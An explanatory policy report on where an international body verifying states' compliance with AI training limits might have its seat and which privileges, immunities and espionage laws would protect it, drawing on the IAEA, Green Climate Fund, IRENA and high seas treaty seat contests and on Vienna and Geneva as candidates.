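# Where an international AI monitoring body would sit, and what legal protection it would need

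## What would an AI monitoring body do, and why does its location matter?

An AI monitoring body would be an international organisation that checks whether states keep to agreed limits on AI development. As of December 2026, nobody has created one. The most similar existing bodies are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. Both send inspectors into plants where governments and companies keep secrets, and both store what the inspectors learn at a headquarters in another country.

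An organisation's seat is the place where it has its legal headquarters, and the host state is the state where the seat is located. An inspected state is one whose data centres, chip factories or laboratories the inspectors visit. Whether anyone could rely on an AI monitoring body depends partly on what these states are allowed to do to its staff, premises and files.

### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies risks from advanced AI, has published a draft treaty that includes such a body. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen articles with commentary. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence, defined as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until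 the dangers are under control. Scher and colleagues offer the text as an illustration and concede that the political will for it does not exist, but it is specific enough to show what an inspectorate would need.

The main limit is on training, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. States would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. So that the body could check compliance, each state would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (a common AI chip) into facilities it has declared to the body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues estimate that a cluster of this size would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the upper one, so a cluster small enough to be exempt could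 not do much forbidden training in a useful time.

Most of the checking would be physical. Inspectors would work inside data centres, with tamper-proof cameras and meters on power and network traffic. States would give 14 days' notice before moving AI chips, so that inspectors could watch. The body could also have a data centre's declared computations rerun, to check whether the operator described them honestly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says the rerun has to happen in a "mutually trusted data center", one that every party believes is secure enough not to leak the work, and calls this "a tall order". The IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, outside Vienna, which analyse nuclear samples, are loosely similar. However, the data centre would handle more sensitive material, because training code and data may themselves be trade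 secrets, while a swab from a centrifuge hall reveals only a little about a plant.

Under the draft, the United States and China would control all this through an Executive Council, of which they are at first the only members. The Council sets policy, adopts the budget, appoints the Director-General and approves challenge inspections, which take place at short notice when another state suspects a breach. It makes these decisions by consensus, and each member can also veto decisions of the technical body below the Council. The Council's members pay the regular budget. Other states may join the treaty, and the Council may invite some of them to its debates, but they cannot vote there.

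The Coalition Technical Body (CTB) handles operations under the Council. Its Director-General serves a four-year term, renewable once, but the Council can recall them at any time. The Director-General can change a threshold alone if delay would be dangerous, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it. The CTB has seven divisions. One tracks chips from manufacture onward, and another checks how their owners use them. Research Controls decides which AI research is off limits. Information Consolidation receives states' declarations, intelligence from their spy agencies and reports from whistleblowers. The other three are Technical Reviews, Administration and Finance, and Legal and Compliance.

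The vetoes matter most for challenge inspections. Any party may request one, but the Council must agree to it by consensus. The draft makes no exception for inspections of the United States or China, so either could block any challenge inspection of itself. Once the Council agrees, the inspected state has 24 hours to open the site. The inspected and requesting states must both approve the inspectors. This is a form of designation, the procedure by which a state accepts or rejects a named inspector. No state has to accept more than twenty challenge inspections a year.

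Scher and colleagues expect each power to keep its own verification effort, built on its intelligence services, rather than rely on the CTB alone. The CTB would have to give both powers everything it receives or produces, unfiltered. Inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC" would also have to attend every monitored training run and approve it in writing. These inspectors seem to be agents of their governments, not CTB staff. If so, the CTB staff's immunities would not cover them, and the states concerned would have to promise them separate protection.

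The draft is detailed, but it does not specify where the CTB would have its seat. The closest it comes is a reference to "CTB facilities" where officials would test AI models. It also has no clause on legal personality (the capacity to sign contracts, own property and appear in court in one's own name) or on privileges or immunities for staff, premises or papers.

Confidentiality, by contrast, comes up in at least five of the articles. CTB staff would see training data only under supervision, with a log of who looked at what. Inspectors could not take storage devices out of a training site. A challenge team would pass on only information relevant to the treaty, and the CTB would have to protect commercial secrets, state secrets and whistleblowers' names. But these are mostly duties of the organisation and its staff, and they would not stop a host state's police from copying the same files.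 The draft provides asylum and safe-conduct travel documents for whistleblowers, but nothing comparable for inspectors.

The gap may be deliberate. Scher and colleagues leave much to annexes and expect separate agreements to cover separate subjects, as with nuclear weapons, where agreements between the IAEA and each state set out the details of inspection. The lawyer Jianyun Huang, in Völkerrechtsblog's *Should AI Be Organized?* (2026), argues for a treaty-based AI organisation that would monitor compliance and borrow from the IAEA, but likewise does not discuss its seat or immunities.

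### Why the body would depend on states

An international organisation has no territory of its own, so its offices stand on land governed by a host state and rely on that state's utilities for electricity and data lines. It can hire guards, but it has to call the local police if a crowd tries to force its way in. Its staff and its member states' delegates need visas from the host, including delegates from states on bad terms with the host. The host could hamper the work just by processing those visas slowly.

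Location would matter more in some ways for an AI body than for a nuclear one. An Nvidia H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so a facility for repeat runs with 10,000 of them would need about 7 megawatts for the chips alone, and it would depend on the host country for the grid connection. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and American export controls on them already cover dozens of countries, so a body outside the United States might need the US government's permission to equip its facility.

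One way to avoid needing a host state is to have no organisation at all. Scher and colleagues point to the treaties on intermediate-range and strategic missiles between Washington and Moscow, under which each side was responsible for inspecting the other. That can work for two states with large intelligence services. But if the United States and China inspected only each other, a third state that had given up its own large training runs would have to trust one of them that both had done the same. Giving such states an independent finding is much of the reason for having a common body.

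### Immunities and the three layers of law

States and organisations manage this dependence through privileges and immunities. These are exemptions from a state's taxes, rules, searches and courts, which the state grants so that the organisation can do its work. Immunity and inviolability are easy to confuse. Immunity means that a court must decline the case if, for example, a builder sues the monitoring body over an unpaid bill. Inviolability bars a state's officials from entering, searching, seizing or detaining without consent, so the police could not search the body's servers unless it agreed. Inviolability is probably more valuable to an inspectorate, because a lawsuit takes months, whereas officials could copy the contents of a seized server in an afternoon.

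The usual standard for most staff is functional immunity, which covers only what their official work requires. A company could not sue an inspector over a damaging report, but the inspector could face an ordinary court for hitting a cyclist while driving off duty. Diplomats have wider immunity, which also covers most private acts. Functional immunity belongs to the organisation rather than the individual, so the organisation decides whether to waive (lift) it in a particular case. Under the UN's 1946 convention, the Secretary-General has a duty to waive an official's immunity when it would obstruct justice and lifting it would not harm the UN.

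Waiver keeps inspectors from abusing their immunity freely, but a state that can block a waiver can also shield an inspector. In the MIRI draft, each Council member can veto the CTB's decisions. If a state accused an inspector of spying and the Director-General agreed to waive immunity, either the United States or China could apparently block the waiver, and so protect an inspector who had been working for it. A treaty would need a special rule for waivers in such cases.

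States usually promise these protections in three kinds of agreement, and the IAEA has all three. Its founding treaty, the Statute of 1956, entitles the agency in general terms to the immunities it needs in every member's territory and leaves the details to later agreements. A general agreement on privileges and immunities followed in 1959. It sets out the details for staff, papers and property, and binds only the members that have accepted it. The IAEA's headquarters agreement, a treaty fixing its rights in its host country, Austria, dates from 1957 and binds no other state. It deals with matters that arise only at the seat, such as the boundaries of the site, police protection and public utilities.

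When an inspector flies from Vienna to a reactor abroad, the headquarters agreement therefore stops protecting them once they leave Austria. Their protection then depends on what the inspected state has accepted and, during a stopover, on what the transit state has accepted. Even a perfect agreement with a friendly host state would not protect a CTB inspector at an airport in Texas or Guizhou.

When immunities take effect also matters. Huang recommends a framework convention first and protocols afterwards, so that obligations grow as states come to agree. The approach is attractive for AI because states agree on little. But if immunities were left for a later protocol, inspectors could be at work before the states they visit had promised them legal protection. The IAEA got its general agreement on immunities two years after it opened. An AI inspectorate that had to register the world's large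 chip clusters in its first 120 days could not wait that long.

Taiwan is a harder case because inspectors would have to go there, but China would not accept it as a party to a treaty between states. Its factories make around 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Scher and colleagues suggest copying the arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear facilities, a trilateral agreement with the United States. Any immunities for chip inspectors in Taiwan would have to come from a similar agreement, since the ordinary layers of legal protection would not apply there.

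### Who could interfere

Interference can come from the host state, an inspected state or an outside power. The host controls entry, policing, electricity and the local courts, and is well placed to tap the organisation's cables. An inspected state deals with the organisation only when a team visits. It can reject a named inspector, hold up equipment at customs or, in the worst case, arrest a team member. An outside power has to work at a distance, by hacking the archive, cutting off the organisation's access to banks and suppliers, or pressuring the host.

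The law protects the organisation unevenly against these threats. The headquarters agreement restrains the host, and the general agreement restrains inspected states that have accepted it. An outside power that has joined neither the founding treaty nor the general agreement has made no promise that the organisation can invoke. Choosing a good seat reduces the threat from the host and may reduce the threat from outside powers, if the host is hard to pressure. It does little about the threat from inspected states.

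One state can hold several of these positions at once. If the body had its seat in the United States, the United States would be its host, a state it inspects, half of its governing Council and one of its main funders. If the seat were in a third country, the United States would no longer be the host but would keep the other roles. Either power could also cut off the body's funding by refusing to agree on a budget, and no legal immunity would prevent that.

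### Where governments stood in late 2026

In the autumn of 2026, several leaders asked for international oversight of AI without settling what form it should take. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). By 23 October, 33 leaders from 31 countries had joined, according to *UNO-KI-Zentrum in Wien* (News.at, 2026). They proposed, among other things, exploring a new institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross capability thresholds. Komaitis supports the appeal's demands for testing but doubts the proposed institution, and prefers linking many separate centres of expertise, much as several organisations share the running of the internet (*AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style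 Network, Not a Global Overseer*, 2026). Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, was also cautious, and at a virtual leaders' meeting in late October he proposed practical cooperation before new structures, such as a pilot scheme for sharing information on serious AI incidents. At the same meeting, Austria offered Vienna as the home of a UN centre for AI.

On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, with independent and credible oversight, Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reported. The next day he told the Security Council that this meant agreeing on common methods to evaluate and verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Such oversight need not involve inspectors.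 China, one of the two states that would run the MIRI body, has promoted its own AI organisation since 2025, with Shanghai as its home. In the other, the United States, President Trump brought company executives together in September to sign an agreement that focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

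## How do international organisations choose their headquarters?

Countries usually offer to host an international organisation once its treaty is under negotiation or in force. The treaty either names the seat or leaves the choice to the conference or board it creates. Austria and China have already offered cities for AI organisations, although no treaty exists yet under which the offers could be accepted.

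States compete to host organisations partly because they expect to gain influence. UBC News' *What does China’s host bid mean for the High Seas Treaty?* (2026) argues that a secretariat's location affects which delegations can afford to attend its meetings and which issues get attention. EJIL: Talk!'s *One Secretariat, Two Continents?* (2026) cites research linking location to staff nationality and funding. Staffing would matter more to an AI inspectorate than to most secretariats, because locally hired technicians would be inside its buildings every day and their own government could put pressure on them.

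### From the call for bids to the vote

If the treaty doesn't name a headquarters, the members invite states to bid and tell them what a host must provide. In 2011 the parties to the UN climate convention sought a host for the Green Climate Fund, which pays for climate projects in developing countries. They asked bidders to show that they could grant the fund and its officials the necessary immunities, and to describe the money and logistical support on offer, according to the decision text in Gender Climate Tracker's *Launching the Green Climate Fund*. In its later process for choosing regional offices, the fund considers only countries that recognise its immunities, then scores their proposals on weighted criteria. An AI inspectorate would be wise to do the same, since otherwise a bidder could make up for weak legal protection by offering a free building.

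A small committee often compares the offers. The Green Climate Fund kept board members who represented candidate countries off its committee, and the others had to sign undertakings of impartiality and confidentiality. Meanwhile diplomats poll each other informally, which lets a weak candidate withdraw before it loses in public and gives a strong candidate time to offer its rivals something in return for their support. Most organisations then try to decide by consensus and vote only if that fails.

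An organisation normally negotiates its headquarters agreement last, after it has rejected the other bidders. It has little bargaining power by then, so it helps to have the host's important promises in the written bid.

### Treaties that name the seat

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, names The Hague as the seat of its inspectorate, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 names Vienna. In both cases the negotiators chose the seat as part of the treaty, so governments knew where the organisation would be before they signed.

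This allowed both organisations to start work before their treaties took effect. A preparatory commission for the chemical weapons inspectorate began work in The Hague in 1993, four years before the convention took effect. The test-ban treaty has never entered into force, because several of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, but its preparatory commission has worked in Vienna since 1997 and runs a worldwide network of stations that detect nuclear explosions.

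The drawback of naming the seat in the treaty is that it is very hard to change. Moving either organisation would apparently require a treaty amendment, and under both treaties an amendment fails if any party votes against it. The host could therefore block a move, even if its own conduct was the reason for moving.

### How the IAEA came to Vienna

States agreed on the IAEA's Statute in New York in October 1956 without naming a seat. They asked a preparatory commission, whose members included the United States and the Soviet Union, to recommend one. It recommended Vienna, and the agency's first General Conference, which was already meeting there, approved the choice in October 1957.

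Austria wanted to host the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and both superpowers accepted Vienna as the location. American, British, French and Soviet troops had occupied Austria until 1955. That October, its parliament declared permanent neutrality, which Moscow had sought as a condition for withdrawing. Hosting an international headquarters gave that neutrality some visible recognition. For the superpowers, a neutral capital meant that neither side's allies would police the building or issue the visas. The University of Vienna's *Austria and the IAEA* adds that Austria never had nuclear weapons or proposed a programme to build them, so it had less reason than most states to want the inspectors' files.

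Neutrality seems to have narrowed the choice to a few cities, but it doesn't fully explain why Vienna was chosen over Geneva. Switzerland was also neutral, and Geneva already housed the UN's European office. Vienna's location, about 60 kilometres from what was then Czechoslovakia, probably helped, and Austria had more to gain than Switzerland from hosting a first large organisation.

The IAEA moved into the Grand Hotel on Vienna's Ringstrasse before it had a proper building, and stayed in a hotel until 1979, as Siegele notes in *A global agency to oversee AI is a tall order*. An AI monitoring body could also put its lawyers and managers in a hotel, but not a secure data centre. Connecting the data centre to the grid alone might take years, so the body would need to know its location earlier than the IAEA did.

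### Songdo and the Green Climate Fund

Six countries bid to host the Green Climate Fund in 2012. South Korea offered Songdo, a new business district near Seoul, and the rival candidates were Geneva, Bonn, Warsaw, Mexico City and Windhoek, the capital of Namibia. The fund's 24-member board heard the offers in Geneva in August and met in Songdo in October to decide. The location of the second meeting gave South Korea a home advantage.

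The Green Climate Fund's board chose its host country through a series of secret ballots, dropping the country with the least support after each round (Williams, *South Korea to host Green Climate Fund*, 2012). Officials from two other climate bodies supervised the count. Once one candidate was left with majority support, the members adopted Songdo by consensus and did not publish the ballot results. The official decision, *Selection of the host country of the Fund* (Green Climate Fund, 2012), mentions only the consensus. This method leaves no record of who opposed the winner, which makes it easier for the losers to keep cooperating.

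It also means that nobody outside the room can be sure why Songdo won. The campaign did involve money and lobbying. Devex's *South Korea wins Green Climate Fund*, which appeared in a sponsored section, reports that South Korea pledged $40 million. The country's president also attended the meeting. The government expected a return, and Kim (2012), in *GCF to use $800 bil. to control global greenhouse gases*, reported estimated economic benefits of about $344 million a year. Regional balance also favoured Songdo, since most international organisations were based in Europe or the United States.

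The United States reportedly favoured South Korea and wanted the fund to be some physical distance from the UN climate secretariat in Bonn, according to Climate Home News' *South Korea selected to host Green Climate Fund*. China also backed Songdo, Devex reported. China and South Korea already shared a seat on the fund's board, with a South Korean deputy minister as the alternate to China's member, according to the membership list in the UNFCCC's 2012 report on the fund.

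China was willing to see a global climate fund hosted by an American military ally. That is mildly encouraging for an AI treaty, but a climate fund holds little secret information. China might well object to the same host for a monitoring body that held files on Chinese chip clusters.

The late choice of headquarters delayed the fund. *Inching Forward* (Schalatek 2012) explains that the fund needed an agreement with its host country to gain legal personality. The World Bank, which held the fund's money as interim trustee, would not conclude its arrangements with the board until it saw such an agreement. According to Williams, Omar El-Arini, the Egyptian board member, objected that negotiating one could take up to a year and that the bank had been more flexible with an earlier fund. Gilbert Metcalf, the American member, replied that legal uncertainty would put contributions at risk. The headquarters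 did not open until December 2013, three years after governments had agreed to create the fund.

### Abu Dhabi and the offices for its rivals

The International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA) chose its seat without a vote. Abu Dhabi, Bonn and Vienna were still candidates when its preparatory commission met in Sharm el-Sheikh, Egypt, in June 2009. A leaked American cable, U.S. Embassy Cairo's *U.S. BROKERS IRENA HEADQUARTERS AGREEMENT* (2009), describes the deal that followed. Germany and Austria withdrew and supported Abu Dhabi. In return, the United Arab Emirates supported an innovation centre in Bonn and an office in Vienna to deal with other international organisations.

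The countries that lost the bid for the headquarters paid for the offices they received instead. Germany offered up to €4 million to set up the Bonn centre and €2–3 million a year to run it, and Austria agreed to fund the Vienna office. The UAE insisted that this money come on top of both countries' ordinary dues. It also required both offices to belong to the secretariat in Abu Dhabi, so that they would not become national centres under German and Austrian control.

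It is less clear how much the American mediation mattered. The embassy credited its own delegation, but Adnan Amin, IRENA's director-general, later said that the UAE had already won by the time of the meeting, according to The National's *Irena's home in Abu Dhabi a 'diplomatic triumph'*. He credited a lobbying campaign led by the foreign minister, good airports, and the fact that no global agency was yet based in the Middle East or the Muslim world. Amin had reason to be polite about his host, whose financial support he called "phenomenal". The two accounts are compatible. If Germany and Austria expected to lose, a deal that gave them an office each was better than nothing, and it let the UAE avoid a divisive vote. DW's *UAE on top* (2009) reported that Germany's environment minister, Sigmar Gabriel, called the outcome a "fair and appropriate compromise".

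All four candidates for interim director-general came from European countries, and Hélène Pelosse of France narrowly won after several rounds of voting.

An AI monitoring body could make similar trades with only some of its functions. A training school or liaison office could go to a losing bidder at little risk. But if the body split its archive of inspection reports between two cities, it would have to worry about two hosts and protect the data link between the sites.

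### The contest over the high seas treaty

In the most recent contest, China is competing with a US-backed bid to host the secretariat of the UN agreement on marine biodiversity beyond national waters, often called the high seas treaty or the BBNJ Agreement. The treaty entered into force on 17 January 2026 and had 105 parties by mid-November. It leaves the choice of seat to the parties' first conference, planned for 11–22 January 2027 in New York. As of early December 2026, the contest is still open.

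The contest to host the High Seas Treaty (BBNJ) secretariat began with three candidates. Chile formally proposed the port of Valparaíso in March 2023, arguing that Latin America had never hosted an environmental secretariat open to all states. Belgium formally entered Brussels in November 2025 and offered rooms in the Residence Palace, close to the European institutions, according to the Belgian government's *Belgium officially submits its candidacy for the BBNJ Secretariat* (2025). China nominated Xiamen in January 2026 and has prepared a high-rise overlooking the sea, according to a state media report, Global Times' *China’s Xiamen joins the bid to host High Seas Treaty secretariat* (2026).

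Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026) sets out the draft voting rules that delegates agreed on in April. The conference would first seek consensus. If that failed, it would hold a secret ballot, and the winner would need two-thirds of the parties present and voting. The candidate with the fewest votes would drop out after each round until two remained. If 105 parties voted, a winner would need 70 votes, so 36 parties that refused to change their votes could prevent a result.

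On 6 November, Belgium and Chile merged their bids. The secretariat would sit in Valparaíso, while Brussels would host meetings of the treaty's subsidiary bodies and the physical infrastructure of its information-sharing platform, the clearing-house. The two governments said they wanted to help the conference reach a decision. The merger probably also helps them against Xiamen, China's candidate. In a three-way ballot, some of Chile's supporters in the developing world might have switched to China if Valparaíso had dropped out first.

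China objected sharply to the joint bid from Belgium and Chile. Xinhua's *China points to problems with Belgium-Chile joint candidature* (2026) lists six objections from Mao Ning, China's foreign ministry spokesperson. The strongest is probably the procedural one, that the bid bundles the seat with the clearing-house arrangements when the treaty lets the conference decide both. Mao also argued that separating the secretariat from a platform it has to manage would raise costs. Mao's claim that none of the major global institutions is in Asia is weaker. The Green Climate Fund and IRENA are both there, so the claim depends on what counts as major.

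Mao also said that Xiamen had quickly won the support of a majority of the parties. Even if that is true, a simple majority would not be enough under the draft rules, and in a secret ballot nobody can check whether governments keep their promises. China also has a financial advantage, since it pays the largest share of the treaty's compulsory budget.

The United States has not ratified the BBNJ treaty, so it has no vote. It still urged the parties to choose Chile and Belgium's joint bid over Xiamen, and suggested that this would let it participate more constructively while it considers ratification, according to El Mostrador's *EE.UU. respalda candidatura de Chile y Bélgica para albergar sede del Tratado* (2026). China replied on 25 November that a non-party has no say, according to Xinhua's *China says U.S. has no say on selection of BBNJ Secretariat seat* (2026). A week later, People's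 Daily Online's *BBNJ secretariat site selection* (2026) still treated the cost of a secretariat split across oceans as an open question.

The stakes here are lower than they would be for an AI body. The marine secretariat will organise meetings and manage information, and nobody expects it to send inspectors into Chinese or American laboratories. If China and the United States fight this hard over where it sits, they are unlikely to let a vote decide the location of an AI inspectorate.

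### Should an AI treaty name the seat?

Under the MIRI draft, a ballot would be pointless because the United States and China could each veto any city. They would have to bargain directly, perhaps trading the choice of city for the Director-General's post or the location of the secure data centre. A larger membership could outvote one of them, but the body would gain little from a headquarters that one of the two main states it inspects did not trust.

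The best argument for naming the seat in the treaty is speed, because the body would have to be ready to receive states' declarations within the 120 days set in the MIRI draft. If the treaty named a city, the host could negotiate the headquarters agreement, pass the necessary laws and start on the data centre while other states were still ratifying. Governments would also know before signing which country's police and courts would operate around the archive.

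Naming the seat early has drawbacks too. It becomes one more issue the negotiations can fail over, and either power could hold out on it to win concessions elsewhere. Negotiators may also have to choose before they know what the body will do. A city that suits a small office for reading declarations may lack the electricity for rerunning large computations. And once the text names a host, that host has less reason to improve its offer, so negotiators should settle the main terms of the headquarters agreement first.

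If negotiators leave the choice of seat until after a treaty is signed, they avoid a dispute during the negotiations but may face it at the first conference of the parties instead. The parties to the high seas treaty will have gone almost a year after its entry into force without choosing a permanent seat. That delay is manageable for a marine secretariat, but an AI inspectorate that started a year late would miss the period when states were moving their chips, and it might never establish how many they had at the start.

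As a compromise, the treaty could name an initial seat and let the governing body move it later without an amendment. The host should have no veto over the move. Negotiators should still choose the initial seat as carefully as a permanent one, because organisations tend to stay where they start. IRENA's members called Abu Dhabi an interim seat in 2009, and the agency is still there.

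## Which places could host it, and what are their strengths and weaknesses?

Vienna, Geneva and The Hague are the most obvious places for an AI monitoring body, because all three have hosted international organisations for decades. Shanghai is a fourth candidate, because China founded an AI organisation there in July 2026. Singapore, Nairobi and the Gulf capitals are less likely. No government appears to have offered to host an AI inspectorate. The bodies that Austria and China have put forward would help states work together on AI but would have no power to inspect anyone.

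Negotiators would want to know whether the host belongs to a military alliance, what legal protection it gives international organisations, and whether it treats spying on them as a crime. They would also ask whether it already has inspectors and laboratories, what the site would cost, and whether the government wants an AI body there.

A host country's neutrality guarantees less than people often assume. The Swiss foreign ministry's page *Neutrality* (FDFA, 2026) traces the law of neutrality to the Hague Conventions of 1907. A neutral state must stay out of wars between other states, give the warring parties no military support and keep them off its territory. In return, they must respect its borders. These duties concern war, so in peacetime a neutral government can still impose sanctions, copy another country's export controls or share intelligence with a friendly power. An inspected state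 would know that a neutral host was not its rival's military ally, but it could not be sure who received the host's intelligence reports.

### Vienna

Vienna has more experience with arms inspection than any other city. The IAEA sends out its inspectors from there, and the preparatory commission for the test-ban treaty runs a data centre there that receives signals from about 300 stations around the world. An AI monitoring body could recruit people who already know how to seal equipment, track samples and negotiate access with plant managers, but it would have to find its chip and software specialists elsewhere.

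The body would also find cheap premises in Vienna. The UN organisations there pay Austria about seven euro cents a year to rent the Vienna International Centre, the office complex they have used since 1979. World Radio Switzerland's *Could Geneva lose its position as the centre for international cooperation?* lists Vienna among the less expensive cities that could take over work from Geneva. Austria has also had a general law on hosting organisations since 2021, so a new body would not have to negotiate every standard exemption from scratch.

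Austria's constitution bars it from joining military alliances or allowing foreign bases. But Austria has belonged to the European Union since 1995 and is bound by EU sanctions once the member states adopt them. Adopting sanctions requires unanimity, so Austria could in principle block a measure that would hamper an organisation in Vienna, though its partners would put it under heavy pressure not to.

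On 27 October 2026, Austrian state secretary Alexander Pröll presented his country's offer to host an AI centre in Vienna to a leaders' meeting that Finland and Norway had called. News.at's *Warum ausgerechnet KI-Pionier Geoffrey Hinton Österreichs Plan für Wien unterstützt* (2026) describes a centre under the UN that could pool technical expertise for evaluating AI models, developing standards and building confidence between states. The Austrian government names the IAEA and the test-ban commission as its models. It also says Vienna is the only one of the UN's four headquarters cities that is in the EU.

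The two models both exist to check on states, so they suggest a more powerful body than the list of tasks does. The Austrian proposal is for a cooperation centre, and nothing in it would send out inspectors or oblige a state to open a data centre. The centre could still strengthen a later bid for an inspectorate by bringing people who test AI models to the city and giving them some practice at working with rival governments.

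The plan's best-known supporter is Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work behind modern machine learning. He met Pröll and Chancellor Christian Stocker in Vienna the day after the presentation. According to the chancellery, he said that no state or company could manage the risks of AI alone, and that he therefore welcomed every serious effort at international cooperation, including Austria's. That reasoning would apply almost equally well to a centre in Geneva. The UN has not decided on the proposal, whose cost and timetable are still open, according to News.at. Austria plans to talk to partners in other regions over the coming months.

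The Greens, an opposition party, like the idea of a centre in Vienna but object that the government has neglected its duties at home. Their digital spokesperson, Süleyman Zorba, pointed out in a press release (APA-OTS, *Zorba/Grüne zu Stocker*, 2026) that the EU's AI Act required every member state to set up national supervisory authorities by 2 August 2025, a deadline Austria had missed by more than a year. He also complained that Austria has no strategy for where large data centres should stand, where their electricity should come from or who should run them.

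The missing authority is embarrassing for a government that wants to host AI oversight, but it would not stop an international body from working. The data centres could be a more serious problem, because Austria would have to find a secure site and enough electricity for the body to rerun declared computations.

### Austria's espionage law

As of early December 2026, Austria apparently still does not punish espionage against the international organisations it hosts unless the spying also harms Austria. The main offence, section 256 of the Criminal Code, carries six months to five years in prison for anyone who sets up, runs or supports a secret intelligence service "to the detriment of the Republic of Austria" (JUSLINE, *§ 256 StGB Geheimer Nachrichtendienst zum Nachteil Österreichs*, 2025). An agent who copied IAEA files for a foreign government might break laws on burglary or hacking, but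 to convict the agent under section 256, prosecutors would have to show that the spying also harmed Austria.

Vindobona's *Is the End of Vienna as a “Spy Haven” in Sight?* links this gap to the city's reputation among spies. It describes the trial of a former Austrian domestic intelligence official on charges including abuse of office, bribery, fraud and spying for Russia to Austria's detriment.

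In 2024 the justice ministry told the Austrian Parliament that it was considering changing the law to cover spying on international organisations and other states, and that talks between ministries had begun that April. The ministry produced a draft in April 2026, but the coalition was still discussing it in August, according to News.at's *Spionagegesetz lässt auf sich warten* (2026). In the same week, the Austrian army emailed all its soldiers a warning about Russian spying.

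Austria's government agreed on a bill on 11 November and sent it out for consultation before a vote in parliament. Spying on an EU institution or on an international organisation with its seat in Austria would carry up to five years in prison, according to News.at's *Regierung verschärft Spionagegesetz* (2026). The maximum for spying on Austria itself would rise to ten years. The Greens had asked for such a law in the spring. In APA-OTS's *Disoski/Grüne* (2026), their foreign affairs spokesperson, Meri Disoski, welcomed the bill and called the existing gap serious.

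Such a law would cover a gap in a headquarters agreement, which restrains the host's own officials but not a foreign agent who rents a flat across the road and intercepts the organisation's wireless traffic. If that is a crime, the police can investigate and arrest the agent. Foreign diplomats would remain immune, and Austria could only expel them, so the bill would be most effective against people whom foreign services recruit locally.

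The proposed law would make it a crime to recruit an agent or to be recruited as one. The provision is aimed at what Jörg Leichtfried, the state secretary responsible for domestic security, called "throwaway agents". A foreign service hires them for one job, such as photographing a facility, and they often don't know whom they are working for. An AI monitoring body would depend on local electricians, cleaners and network technicians, and any of them could receive such an offer.

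Austria has also become stricter without the new law. Foreign minister Beate Meinl-Reisinger said that the current coalition, in office since March 2025, had refused entry visas in 63 cases under its accreditation policy for diplomats and expelled eight Russian diplomats. Russia's embassy had taken down three of its antenna installations. This strictness could cause trouble for an AI body if Austria refused a visa to a member state's chosen delegate.

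### Geneva

Switzerland probably has the most convenient law for a new organisation. Its Host State Act, in force since 2008, lists the kinds of body that can receive privileges and immunities and the protections available to them, such as inviolable premises and archives. It lets the Federal Council, the Swiss government, conclude an agreement with an organisation without first seeking parliament's approval. This speed would help an AI body that had to start work within months, and could spare it a delay like the Green Climate Fund's. The Act also provides for financial help, and a public foundation lends organisations money for buildings.

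Swiss neutrality is older and better known than Austria's, but Swiss politicians disagree about how strict it should be. Switzerland adopted the EU's sanctions on Russia in 2022. In response, an isolationist group backed by the right-wing Swiss People's Party launched an initiative to write permanent neutrality into the constitution, according to Bloomberg's *Swiss Voters Set to Reject Stricter Neutrality, Early Poll Shows*. The initiative would have barred sanctions against states at war unless the UN had adopted them first. It would also have allowed military cooperation with other countries only when someone had attacked Switzerland or was preparing to.

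The Swiss government argued in *Neutrality Initiative* that a neutral country may take part in sanctions and that doing so supports the international order. The upper house of parliament was willing to put permanent armed neutrality into the constitution but did not want to restrict sanctions, Swissinfo reported. On 27 September 2026, 70.15 per cent of voters rejected the neutrality initiative.

Switzerland therefore remains free to join sanctions that the UN has not approved. If the EU penalised a Chinese chip company, the Swiss government could do the same, and Beijing might then doubt that the host was impartial. But Switzerland would have a choice, whereas Austria and the Netherlands would have to apply the EU's decision. A stricter rule on joining sanctions would have made Swiss conduct easier to predict, but it would not have changed much for the inspectors, whose access to Chinese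 sites depends on China.

Geneva has no inspectorate comparable to the IAEA. The Biological Weapons Convention has a small support office in the city but no inspectors, because its members never agreed on how to verify compliance. Switzerland has useful technical facilities elsewhere. The government laboratory at Spiez analyses samples for the chemical weapons inspectorate, and the national supercomputing centre in Lugano runs a machine with more than 10,000 Nvidia chips. An AI monitoring body could hardly share a university computer for confidential reruns, but the machine shows that Switzerland can power and run a facility of roughly the right size.

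Swiss espionage law may not cover spying on a monitoring body in Geneva. Article 272 of the Criminal Code punishes political spying for a foreign state to the detriment of Switzerland or its nationals, residents or organisations, but it is not obvious whether an intergovernmental body counts as one of Switzerland's organisations. The body could ask Switzerland to make spying on it an explicit offence before accepting an offer to host it.

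Geneva's main weakness is cost. World Radio Switzerland's *Other cities vie to lure Geneva organisations* counts 40 international organisations and nearly 500 NGOs in the city, and many of them have lost American money. A Reuters survey in TimesLIVE's *UN presence in Geneva shrinks amid waning funding and US support* (2026) found in May that organisations had cut more than 3,000 Geneva jobs since 2025 or were moving them to cheaper places, including about a fifth of UN posts. In September, Swissinfo's *More than 2,800 jobs lost in International Geneva since Trump took office* (2026) gave a slightly lower figure, probably because the Reuters survey included jobs that had not yet gone.

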